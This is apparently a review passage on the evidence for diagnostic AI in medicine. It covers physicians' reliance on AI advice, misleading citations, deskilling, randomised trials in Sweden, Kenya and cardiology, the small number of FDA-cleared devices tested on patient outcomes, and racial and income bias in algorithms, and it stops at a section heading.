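People did better with AI than without it, but human-AI pairs usually did worse than the better partner alone. Pairs beat both partners mainly when the human was the stronger one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They give two examples from one research team, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People identified birds correctly in 81% of cases alone and 90% with AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews in 55% of cases alone and 69% with AI, still below the AI's 73%.

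The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before any of the trials in the earlier table, and many of the participants were students or online workers. Yet the three trials of physicians fit the pattern. In each, the AI outperformed physicians working alone, and physicians improved with its help but did not surpass it. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right about the cause, physicians will find it harder to add anything by overruling the models as the models improve.

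### Where the gains and losses come from

The overall score of a physician working with AI doesn't show whether the physician ignored good advice or followed bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough detail to separate the two. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, which gave 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from medical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

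Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The paper gives enough counts to sort all the decisions by who was right at the start.

| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
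| Total | | 736 | 608 |

Assisted accuracy is the share of cases that fall into one of three groups: the physician and the AI were both right and the physician kept the answer, the physician adopted correct advice, or the physician resisted wrong advice.

(467 + 110 + 31) / 736 = 608 / 736 = 82.6%

The second and third parts depend on how often each situation arises and on what physicians do when it arises. Correct advice could help in 23.2% of decisions (171 of 736), and physicians adopted it 64.3% of the time. Wrong advice could do harm in 6.5% of decisions (48 of 736), and they resisted it 64.6% of the time. The same sum can therefore be written as follows:

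63.5% + (23.2% × 64.3%) + (6.5% × 64.6%) = 82.6%

The AI alone was right in 644 decisions (473 + 171), or 87.5%. The physicians gave 36 fewer correct answers than they would have by copying the AI every time. They missed 61 by not adopting correct advice and another six by abandoning a correct answer that the AI agreed with, while they got only 31 right by resisting wrong advice.

Overruling an AI raises accuracy only if the physician is right more often than the AI in those cases. Here, physicians did not follow the AI in 92 decisions where one of the two had been right, and the physicians were right in 31 of these, about one in three. If they had always known when to follow the AI and when to overrule it, they would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94.0%. The physicians therefore had knowledge that the AI lacked, but they could not reliably tell when to use it.

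Physicians would have improved their score most by being more willing to follow the AI. They would have had about 27 more correct answers if they had adopted 80% of its correct advice, but only about seven more if they had instead resisted 80% of its wrong advice, because the AI was seldom wrong when they were right. These counts give every error the same weight, though, and a patient harmed because a doctor dropped a correct diagnosis on the AI's advice would have been better off without the AI.

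Bentegeac and colleagues found physicians even more reluctant to change their answers. When physicians were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in only 85 of 178 cases (48%). Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seem to include answers on which GPT-5 agreed with the physician, so they don't show how well physicians resist wrong advice.

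### Citations that make wrong answers convincing

Developers often add citations so that doctors can check an AI's answer. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, citations made physicians more likely to accept the answer, whether it was correct or wrong.

| What physicians did | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
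| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who had been right gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the wrong advice they received. Without such a citation, they almost always kept their correct answer, giving it up only twice.

It was reasonable for the physicians to pay attention to the citations. The AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting citation, and 65.8% when they did not. But a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

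Physicians also gave too much weight to the lack of a supporting citation. In the 75 disagreements where they saw no such citation and one side was right, the AI was right in 50, but physicians followed it in only 17 of those. They therefore rejected nearly all the wrong answers in this group partly because they distrusted unsupported answers in general.

The fall in resistance from 92.0% (confidence interval 79% to 100%) to 34.8% (17% to 53%) is large, but it is based on 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer plausible may have judged the cited passages more generously. To show that citations cause the effect, researchers would have to attach different citations to the same answers.

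The study also can't show how much of the overall gain came from the AI. Every physician answered first alone and then with AI, and nobody reconsidered an answer without AI or looked it up elsewhere. The study used only questions for which the system had rated its retrieved passages sufficient, and fewer than half of the questions in the original collection met that condition. The AI might be wrong more often on questions its sources cover poorly.

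### How much of this is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It can lead a doctor to adopt a false finding or overlook a real one that the machine didn't flag. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed experiments in which accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. He considers this evidence weaker than the evidence that AI helps doctors find abnormalities on images, because it comes from single studies or designs with important limitations.

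In a difficult case, a doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens, using 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them.

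When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could be automation bias, and it was not statistically significant.

The assistant still helped on balance. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The study design favoured the assistant, because doctors without it had no reference material. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes it.

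The format of AI advice may affect how well doctors catch its mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with GPT-4 advice in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Accuracy of the advice | Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points, 95% confidence interval) |
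|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the other two formats. One possible reason is that doctors, who are trained to consider several possible diagnoses, feel less need to think of others when a list already looks thorough.

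Step-by-step reasoning had the best result, but its advice was also the most accurate. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. However, this also removed the cases in which the advice could make the most difference. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still favoured the step-by-step format. Developers therefore have reason to test the format further, but not to assume that explanations protect against errors.

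Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect of explanations across their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the same research and found that explanations were associated with better results when people also learned whether their answers were correct, and with worse results when they did not. Other differences between the studies may explain this pattern, but it is plausible that people need to see an AI fail before they can recognise its unreliable explanations. An emergency doctor may never learn the final diagnosis of a patient who moves to another ward, so a hospital would have to provide this feedback deliberately.

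Training may help physicians use AI, though it doesn't seem to fully protect them from its errors. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which physicians who had taken an AI literacy course scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it. But Sánchez describes another trial in which wrong AI advice still misled physicians with such training.

Asking doctors to decide before seeing the AI's opinion, another common proposal, brought no advantage in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Overall scores were similar whether the doctor or the AI went first, and scores for the final diagnosis and next steps were 8.9 points higher when the AI went first.

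The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, but in only 3% when the AI went first. When it went second, the AI could see the physician's answers, so its opinion was not independent. A hospital that wants an independent check could withhold the physician's answers from the AI until it has finished its assessment.

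### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

Doctors who rely on AI might become less able to diagnose without it, which would also make them worse at noticing its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after 19 doctors began using it regularly. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, equivalent to 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examined.

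The study shows that detection fell after the introduction of AI, but not that AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, noted that other factors may have influenced the result, such as the number of colonoscopies. Busier doctors may have less time for each patient. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. A comparison with doctors who did not start using AI would have helped to separate these explanations. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a reason for further research rather than an established effect.

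If the loss is real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without AI. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, detection rates were 9 and 14 percentage points higher with AI than without it. Those gains are larger than the 6-point fall, although they come from other hospitals with different starting rates. A clinic where AI is always available might still find more adenomas overall, but one that used it only on some days, or lost access to it, would find fewer on the days without it than it did before adopting AI.

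There is little evidence on whether colonoscopy AI improves or erodes doctors' skills over time, as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) notes. Doctors could in principle learn from it if it repeatedly draws their attention to growths they would have missed. That may depend on whether they keep searching the screen themselves or wait for the software to mark something.

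*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, on how dependent clinicians already are: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

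Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, told the same reporter that he once had similar fears about keyhole surgery. He worried that younger surgeons would not know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they could handle many of those complications without opening it.

Losing a skill can be harmless when better technology makes it unnecessary. But hospitals that use AI to inform doctors still rely on those doctors to catch its errors, so they can't yet treat unaided diagnosis as obsolete. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance with and without AI. A hospital that measured only assisted performance could see its detection rate rise while its doctors became worse at working alone.

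## Do patients fare better when AI is used?

A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes what doctors do and that change improves the patient's health. A few randomised trials of AI have found fewer deaths or vascular events such as strokes. Most trials have been too small or too short to detect such effects, or have measured something else, such as how quickly doctors read a scan.

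### From a better test to better health

Greater accuracy can fail to help patients for several reasons. In the pooled radiology studies described earlier, radiologists found 79 of 100 cancers with AI and 67 without it. If doctors would soon have found half of the 12 extra cancers anyway, and earlier treatment changed the outcome for a third of the rest, only two patients would benefit.

Doctors may also fail to act on a correct result. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 121 clinicians assessed remote cases of sore throat for streptococcal infection. Their predictions were better with AI than with the Centor score, a familiar checklist of symptoms. Yet in negative cases they ordered more confirmatory tests with AI, at a mean rate of 0.45 or 0.51 depending on the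 format of the AI's explanation, compared with 0.30 with the checklist. They also trusted the AI less. The AI's advice was always correct in this experiment, so the extra tests could not have improved on it.

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons why an accurate model may not help. Sometimes nobody is clearly responsible for responding to an alert, or the alert arrives after staff have recognised the problem, as happened with many of the sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan.

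Researchers need to compare similar patients treated with and without AI to find out whether it helps despite these obstacles. Hospitals that buy AI may have more staff or better equipment, so their patients might do better anyway. Random assignment deals with this problem, but few researchers have used it. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, a June 2026 review, found little robust evidence that AI reduces deaths, because most studies analyzed existing records.

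### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial was the first randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to be completed, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI.

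In the group screened without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the trial does not show what would happen if AI cleared women by itself.

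| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper from July 2026. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial used them as its main measure because they show what screening missed.

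The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates correspond to about 82 cases with AI and 93 without it.

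However, Gommers and colleagues aimed to show only that AI was not much worse, which they defined beforehand as an increase of no more than 20%. The upper limit of 18% meets that condition. They wrote, in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), that the trial was not large enough to show superiority. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48), but these are descriptive counts and could easily differ by chance.

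AI did not meaningfully increase false alarms. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, or about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists called back 2.2% of those screened with AI and 2.0% of those screened without it.

Earlier results from the trial also showed that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Lund University, whose researchers ran the trial, notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. A screening programme that can't recruit enough of them may benefit more from doing about as well with far fewer readings than from a small rise in sensitivity.

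### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have harmed the patient. A woman with an overdiagnosed breast cancer may have surgery or radiotherapy she does not need, and neither she nor her doctor can tell that it is unnecessary. Yet her cancer counts as a true positive, so overdiagnosis raises a screening test's measured sensitivity.

The Swedish figures show how this works. Doctors don't biopsy women whose mammograms look clear, so the only known cancers are those found at screening and those that appear in the interval. Sensitivity is the first group's share of the total:

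With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

The published figure of 73.8% uses unrounded numbers. If AI had found the same extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore does not depend on having fewer interval cancers.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the remaining 1.2 extra cancers per 1,000 may be ones that the next screening round would have found, and treating them earlier could help. Others may be overdiagnosed. The trial has not yet shown how many belong to each group.

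The European panel considers a benefit more likely than overdiagnosis because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues' results partly support this view. Sensitivity was higher with AI for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. But some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm, so tumour type can't show whether the additional cancers were overdiagnosed. Later screening rounds would provide better evidence. If AI only finds cancers sooner, those rounds should find fewer cancers among the women who had AI. If the excess never shrank, that would point to overdiagnosis.

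No trial has shown that AI in breast screening prevents deaths. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review, notes that results on deaths are still to come, and that the randomised trial evidence that AI increases cancer detection comes from one country and one AI system.

A newer, more accurate version of the software may not prevent more interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which the Swedish trial used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share was 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one.

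### Primary care in Kenya

In Kenya, clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of the primary care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI assistant at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. The assistant used GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the officer filled it in. It showed a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one, and the officer could ignore the signal.

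The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which officers had AI. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of family physicians, who also didn't know which officers had AI, decided which events counted as treatment failure.

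Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) when AI was used and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) when it was not. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

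| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |

AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because it is used mostly in the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic mostly removes the problem, because it compares patients within the same clinic.

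The real results fit this explanation, since the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjusted result is still a better guide than a simple count of failures, but unlike the count, it depends on the model.

### What the Kenyan trial rules out

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, which narrowly excludes a halving. In a second analysis, they estimated that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. Since about 20 in 1,000 patients had a treatment failure, 13 fewer would be more than a halving. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but not impossible.

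A modest benefit would still be worth having. If the estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, AI prevents one failure for every 200 patients. The language model cost about four US cents per patient, so preventing each failure would cost about $8 in model fees, excluding software and training.

The trial was too small to reveal a rare harm, so it can't show that AI is as safe as ordinary care. Seventeen patients without AI and 14 with it died or were admitted to hospital, and the reviewers blamed none of these events on the AI. Simulations after the trial suggested that researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events.

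The officers' responses to alerts may explain part of the weak result. The physician panel reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert.

| Panel's finding | Cases out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| AI's advice neutral | 40 |
| AI's advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Officer followed it partly | 573 |
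| Officer did not follow it | 232 |
| Officer's response clinically justified | 284 |
| Officer's response not justified | 716 |

The advice was usually good, but the panel thought that officers responded badly to it in seven out of ten cases. Officers ignored the alert in at most 232 of the 716 responses judged unjustified. In at least 484, they followed some of the advice, so the usual problem was probably that they made one recommended change but left out another that mattered.

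AI did improve the officers' notes. In a panel's review of 2,000 consultations, the odds of a better rating with AI were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the note. Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of better care. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the panel may have been rating the AI's writing as much as the officers' decisions, and a treatment plan helps patients only if they receive the treatment.

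The clinics may also have had less room for improvement than most, because the company that runs them already audits its officers and gives them feedback. A rural public clinic could benefit more, but it might lack the drugs and tests that the AI recommends.

### Heart disease, stroke and hospital alerts

Other trials have had more encouraging results. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials and counted 22 with a significant benefit on the main measure. Two of the 22 showed only that AI was no worse than the alternative, and many of the others measured steps in care, such as the time a procedure took, which AI shortened in all six trials that measured it.

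Only three trials used death, a new vascular event or the return of a disease as their main measure. Results favoured AI in all three, although one used it to guide a heart procedure rather than to make a diagnosis. The table shows the other two and the largest trial in the review.

| Trial | Patients | Main measure | Ratio, AI to ordinary care (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke care, China | 21,603 | New vascular events within three months | 0.74 (0.58–0.93) |
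| Alerts from heart tracings, Taiwan | 15,965 | Deaths within 90 days | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| AI stethoscopes, UK | 1,553,175 | New diagnoses of heart failure | 0.94 (0.86–1.02) |

In the first two rows, a ratio below 1 is good because it means fewer strokes, heart attacks or deaths. In the third, the researchers hoped for a ratio above 1, because the stethoscopes were supposed to reveal undiagnosed heart failure. They gave the devices and training to the doctors of some groups of patients and not others. Patients whose doctors never used the device on them would have diluted the effect, so the result is better evidence of what handing out AI stethoscopes achieves than of how accurate they are.

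In the stroke trial, *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026) randomly assigned 77 hospitals, 38 of which used the AI system. Every patient had already had a stroke, and BMJ Group describes the system as a tool for managing patients in hospital and preventing further strokes. The fall in vascular events is therefore good evidence that AI can improve health, but not that it does so through better diagnosis. The system may have worked mainly by prompting doctors to give treatments they already knew about.

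Pooling the trials adds little certainty. Ong and colleagues combined the stroke trial with two others and found 26% fewer major cardiovascular events, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant when they left out any one of the three. They rated the certainty of this finding as low. Only seven of the 31 trials had a low risk of bias.

The evidence is even less certain for alerts that a hospital patient's condition is getting worse. For systems that use a predictive model, Yin and colleagues estimated an odds ratio for death of 1.22 (range 0.61 to 2.31). These systems could therefore substantially reduce or increase deaths.

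That average leaves out CONCERN, a much larger trial with a better result, because the trial's figures combine ordinary wards with intensive care. CONCERN's algorithm searches nurses' records for signs of worry. According to NEJM Journal Watch, across 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital with the system and 0.95% without it, a difference of four deaths per 1,000 admissions.

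Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* also reports a 24.9% higher risk of unplanned transfers to intensive care. Patients may have survived because staff moved them in time, so a trial that measured only transfers would have wrongly suggested that the system caused harm. The same page gives an 11.2% shorter hospital stay, but Yin and colleagues cite a corrected figure of about 4%.

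Researchers are running further trials. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for one in South Korea, in which hospitals will start using a cardiac arrest prediction system at different, randomly chosen times.

### Three outcome studies for 1,357 devices

Most AI products on the market have not been tested in a trial of this kind. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

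| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes included death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. For 28 of the 34 devices, the main outcome measured was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect indicator of health.

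The true number of tested devices is probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues took the trial links from the FDA's summaries of each device, which may omit trials that outside researchers ran later. Their table lists no trial conducted entirely in one country outside the US, so it seems to have missed the Swedish mammography trial, even though Transpara has US clearance. The paper may also overcount prospective trials, because it calls all 34 prospective while its table describes four as retrospective.

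Most devices would lack such evidence even if the count were much too low. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a separate analysis of 691 devices cleared by 2023, found that only six reported a randomised trial.

Abulibdeh and colleagues' count can't show how many of the 1,357 devices should have had an outcome trial, because they did not compare AI with other medical devices or classify all the AI devices by risk and by how much a doctor supervises them. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, and manufacturers could argue that many of them only measure or sort images. Nobody expects proof that a program for measuring the size of a heart chamber saves lives, and hospitals don't demand such proof for a new thermometer.

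The reply is fair for devices that replace one measurement with an equally good one. If the program and an expert measure the heart chamber equally well, doctors will make the same decisions, and earlier research on those decisions still applies. Software that sorts images by urgency needs different evidence. In one trial that Ong and colleagues reviewed, software that flagged blocked brain arteries on scans cut the time from a patient's arrival to the start of the procedure by 11 minutes. If other research has established that faster treatment prevents disability, the manufacturer may not need to prove it again, but should check that patients lower down the list don't wait too long.

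The argument is weakest for devices that find disease doctors would otherwise miss. The extra cancers that AI finds may be smaller or slower-growing than those in the trials that showed treatment was worthwhile, so a manufacturer can't assume that treating them brings the same benefit.

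## Does AI work equally well for all patients?

AI systems often work better for some groups of patients than for others. Researchers have found lower accuracy on darker skin, more missed disease in women, Black patients and people on low incomes, and weaker reasoning in French than in English. Nobody knows how common these gaps are, because many studies report only an overall figure. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), a review of 18 studies, found only six that reported results by skin tone. Researchers also often lack the data to check for gaps. Yang, Liu and colleagues used five public collections of chest X-rays in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), and only two of the collections record patients' race.

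A system's overall sensitivity can be high even when its sensitivity differs widely between groups of patients. Suppose nine in ten patients with a cancer belong to one group. If a system finds 90% of cases in that group but only 60% in everyone else, its overall sensitivity is still 87%.

### How unequal performance arises

The simplest cause of unequal performance is missing data. A model trained mostly on pictures of light skin has few examples of how melanoma looks on dark skin. But more pictures don't always solve the problem. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that under-representation does not fully explain the racial gaps in chest X-ray models.

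Another cause is errors in the labels, the recorded answers a model learns from. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, note that doctors miss chronic obstructive pulmonary disease more often in Black patients than in white ones. Medical records therefore list some ill Black patients as healthy, and a model trained on those records can learn to repeat the mistake. Testing the model on similar records won't reveal the mistake, because the model's wrong answer will match the doctor's.

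Differences in care also affect the data available to a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have less contact with health services, or may go to teaching clinics where doctors reason differently. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has a short record, which can look like a healthy person's.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Developers sometimes train a model on a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what the hospital wants to know. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* (Stoyanovich and Wood) reprints the study in full.

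US health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, not to diagnose disease. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra nursing support and more appointments. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. Doctors decided whether to enrol their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile. The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs, since sicker people generally cost more to treat.

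Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs, so by that test the algorithm was fair. But at the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease than white patients with the same score.

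Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, because Black patients received less of it. The algorithm predicted these lower costs accurately and therefore ranked Black patients as healthier than they were, even though it did not use race as an input.

The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the same records, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

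| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme. The patients selected this way also accounted for more of the illness, which the programme was meant to find, and less of the spending.

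A more widely quoted figure comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used illnesses from the year the algorithm was meant to predict, so no real algorithm could match it. The 26.7% in the table is a more realistic guide to what a better label can achieve.

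*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered a single algorithm at one medical centre. But the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers switched to a label that combined illness with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

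Doctors did little to correct the algorithm's bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If patients with the same scores had been chosen at random, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If those with the most predicted illness had been chosen, the share would have been 26.9%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor's final decision will remove an algorithm's bias.

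### Whom do chest X-ray models wrongly clear?

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on 707,626 chest X-rays from three US collections. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with an abnormal X-ray whom the model labelled as having no finding. In a collection from Boston, the only one with data on race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Hispanic women were underdiagnosed more often than white women.

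The results differed in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, a research hospital that selects its patients. There, the models missed more disease in men and in people over 80. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the collection includes so few very old patients.

The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models erred towards labelling these patients healthy, rather than simply being less accurate for them. In effect, the models applied a stricter threshold for detecting disease in these groups.

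The ranking also changed with the measure. Among patients cleared by a model, a smaller share of women than men were in fact ill, and a smaller share of younger people than older ones. Younger people did better on this measure, even though those who were ill were more likely to be wrongly cleared, because few young people in the data were ill.

### Three measures of fairness

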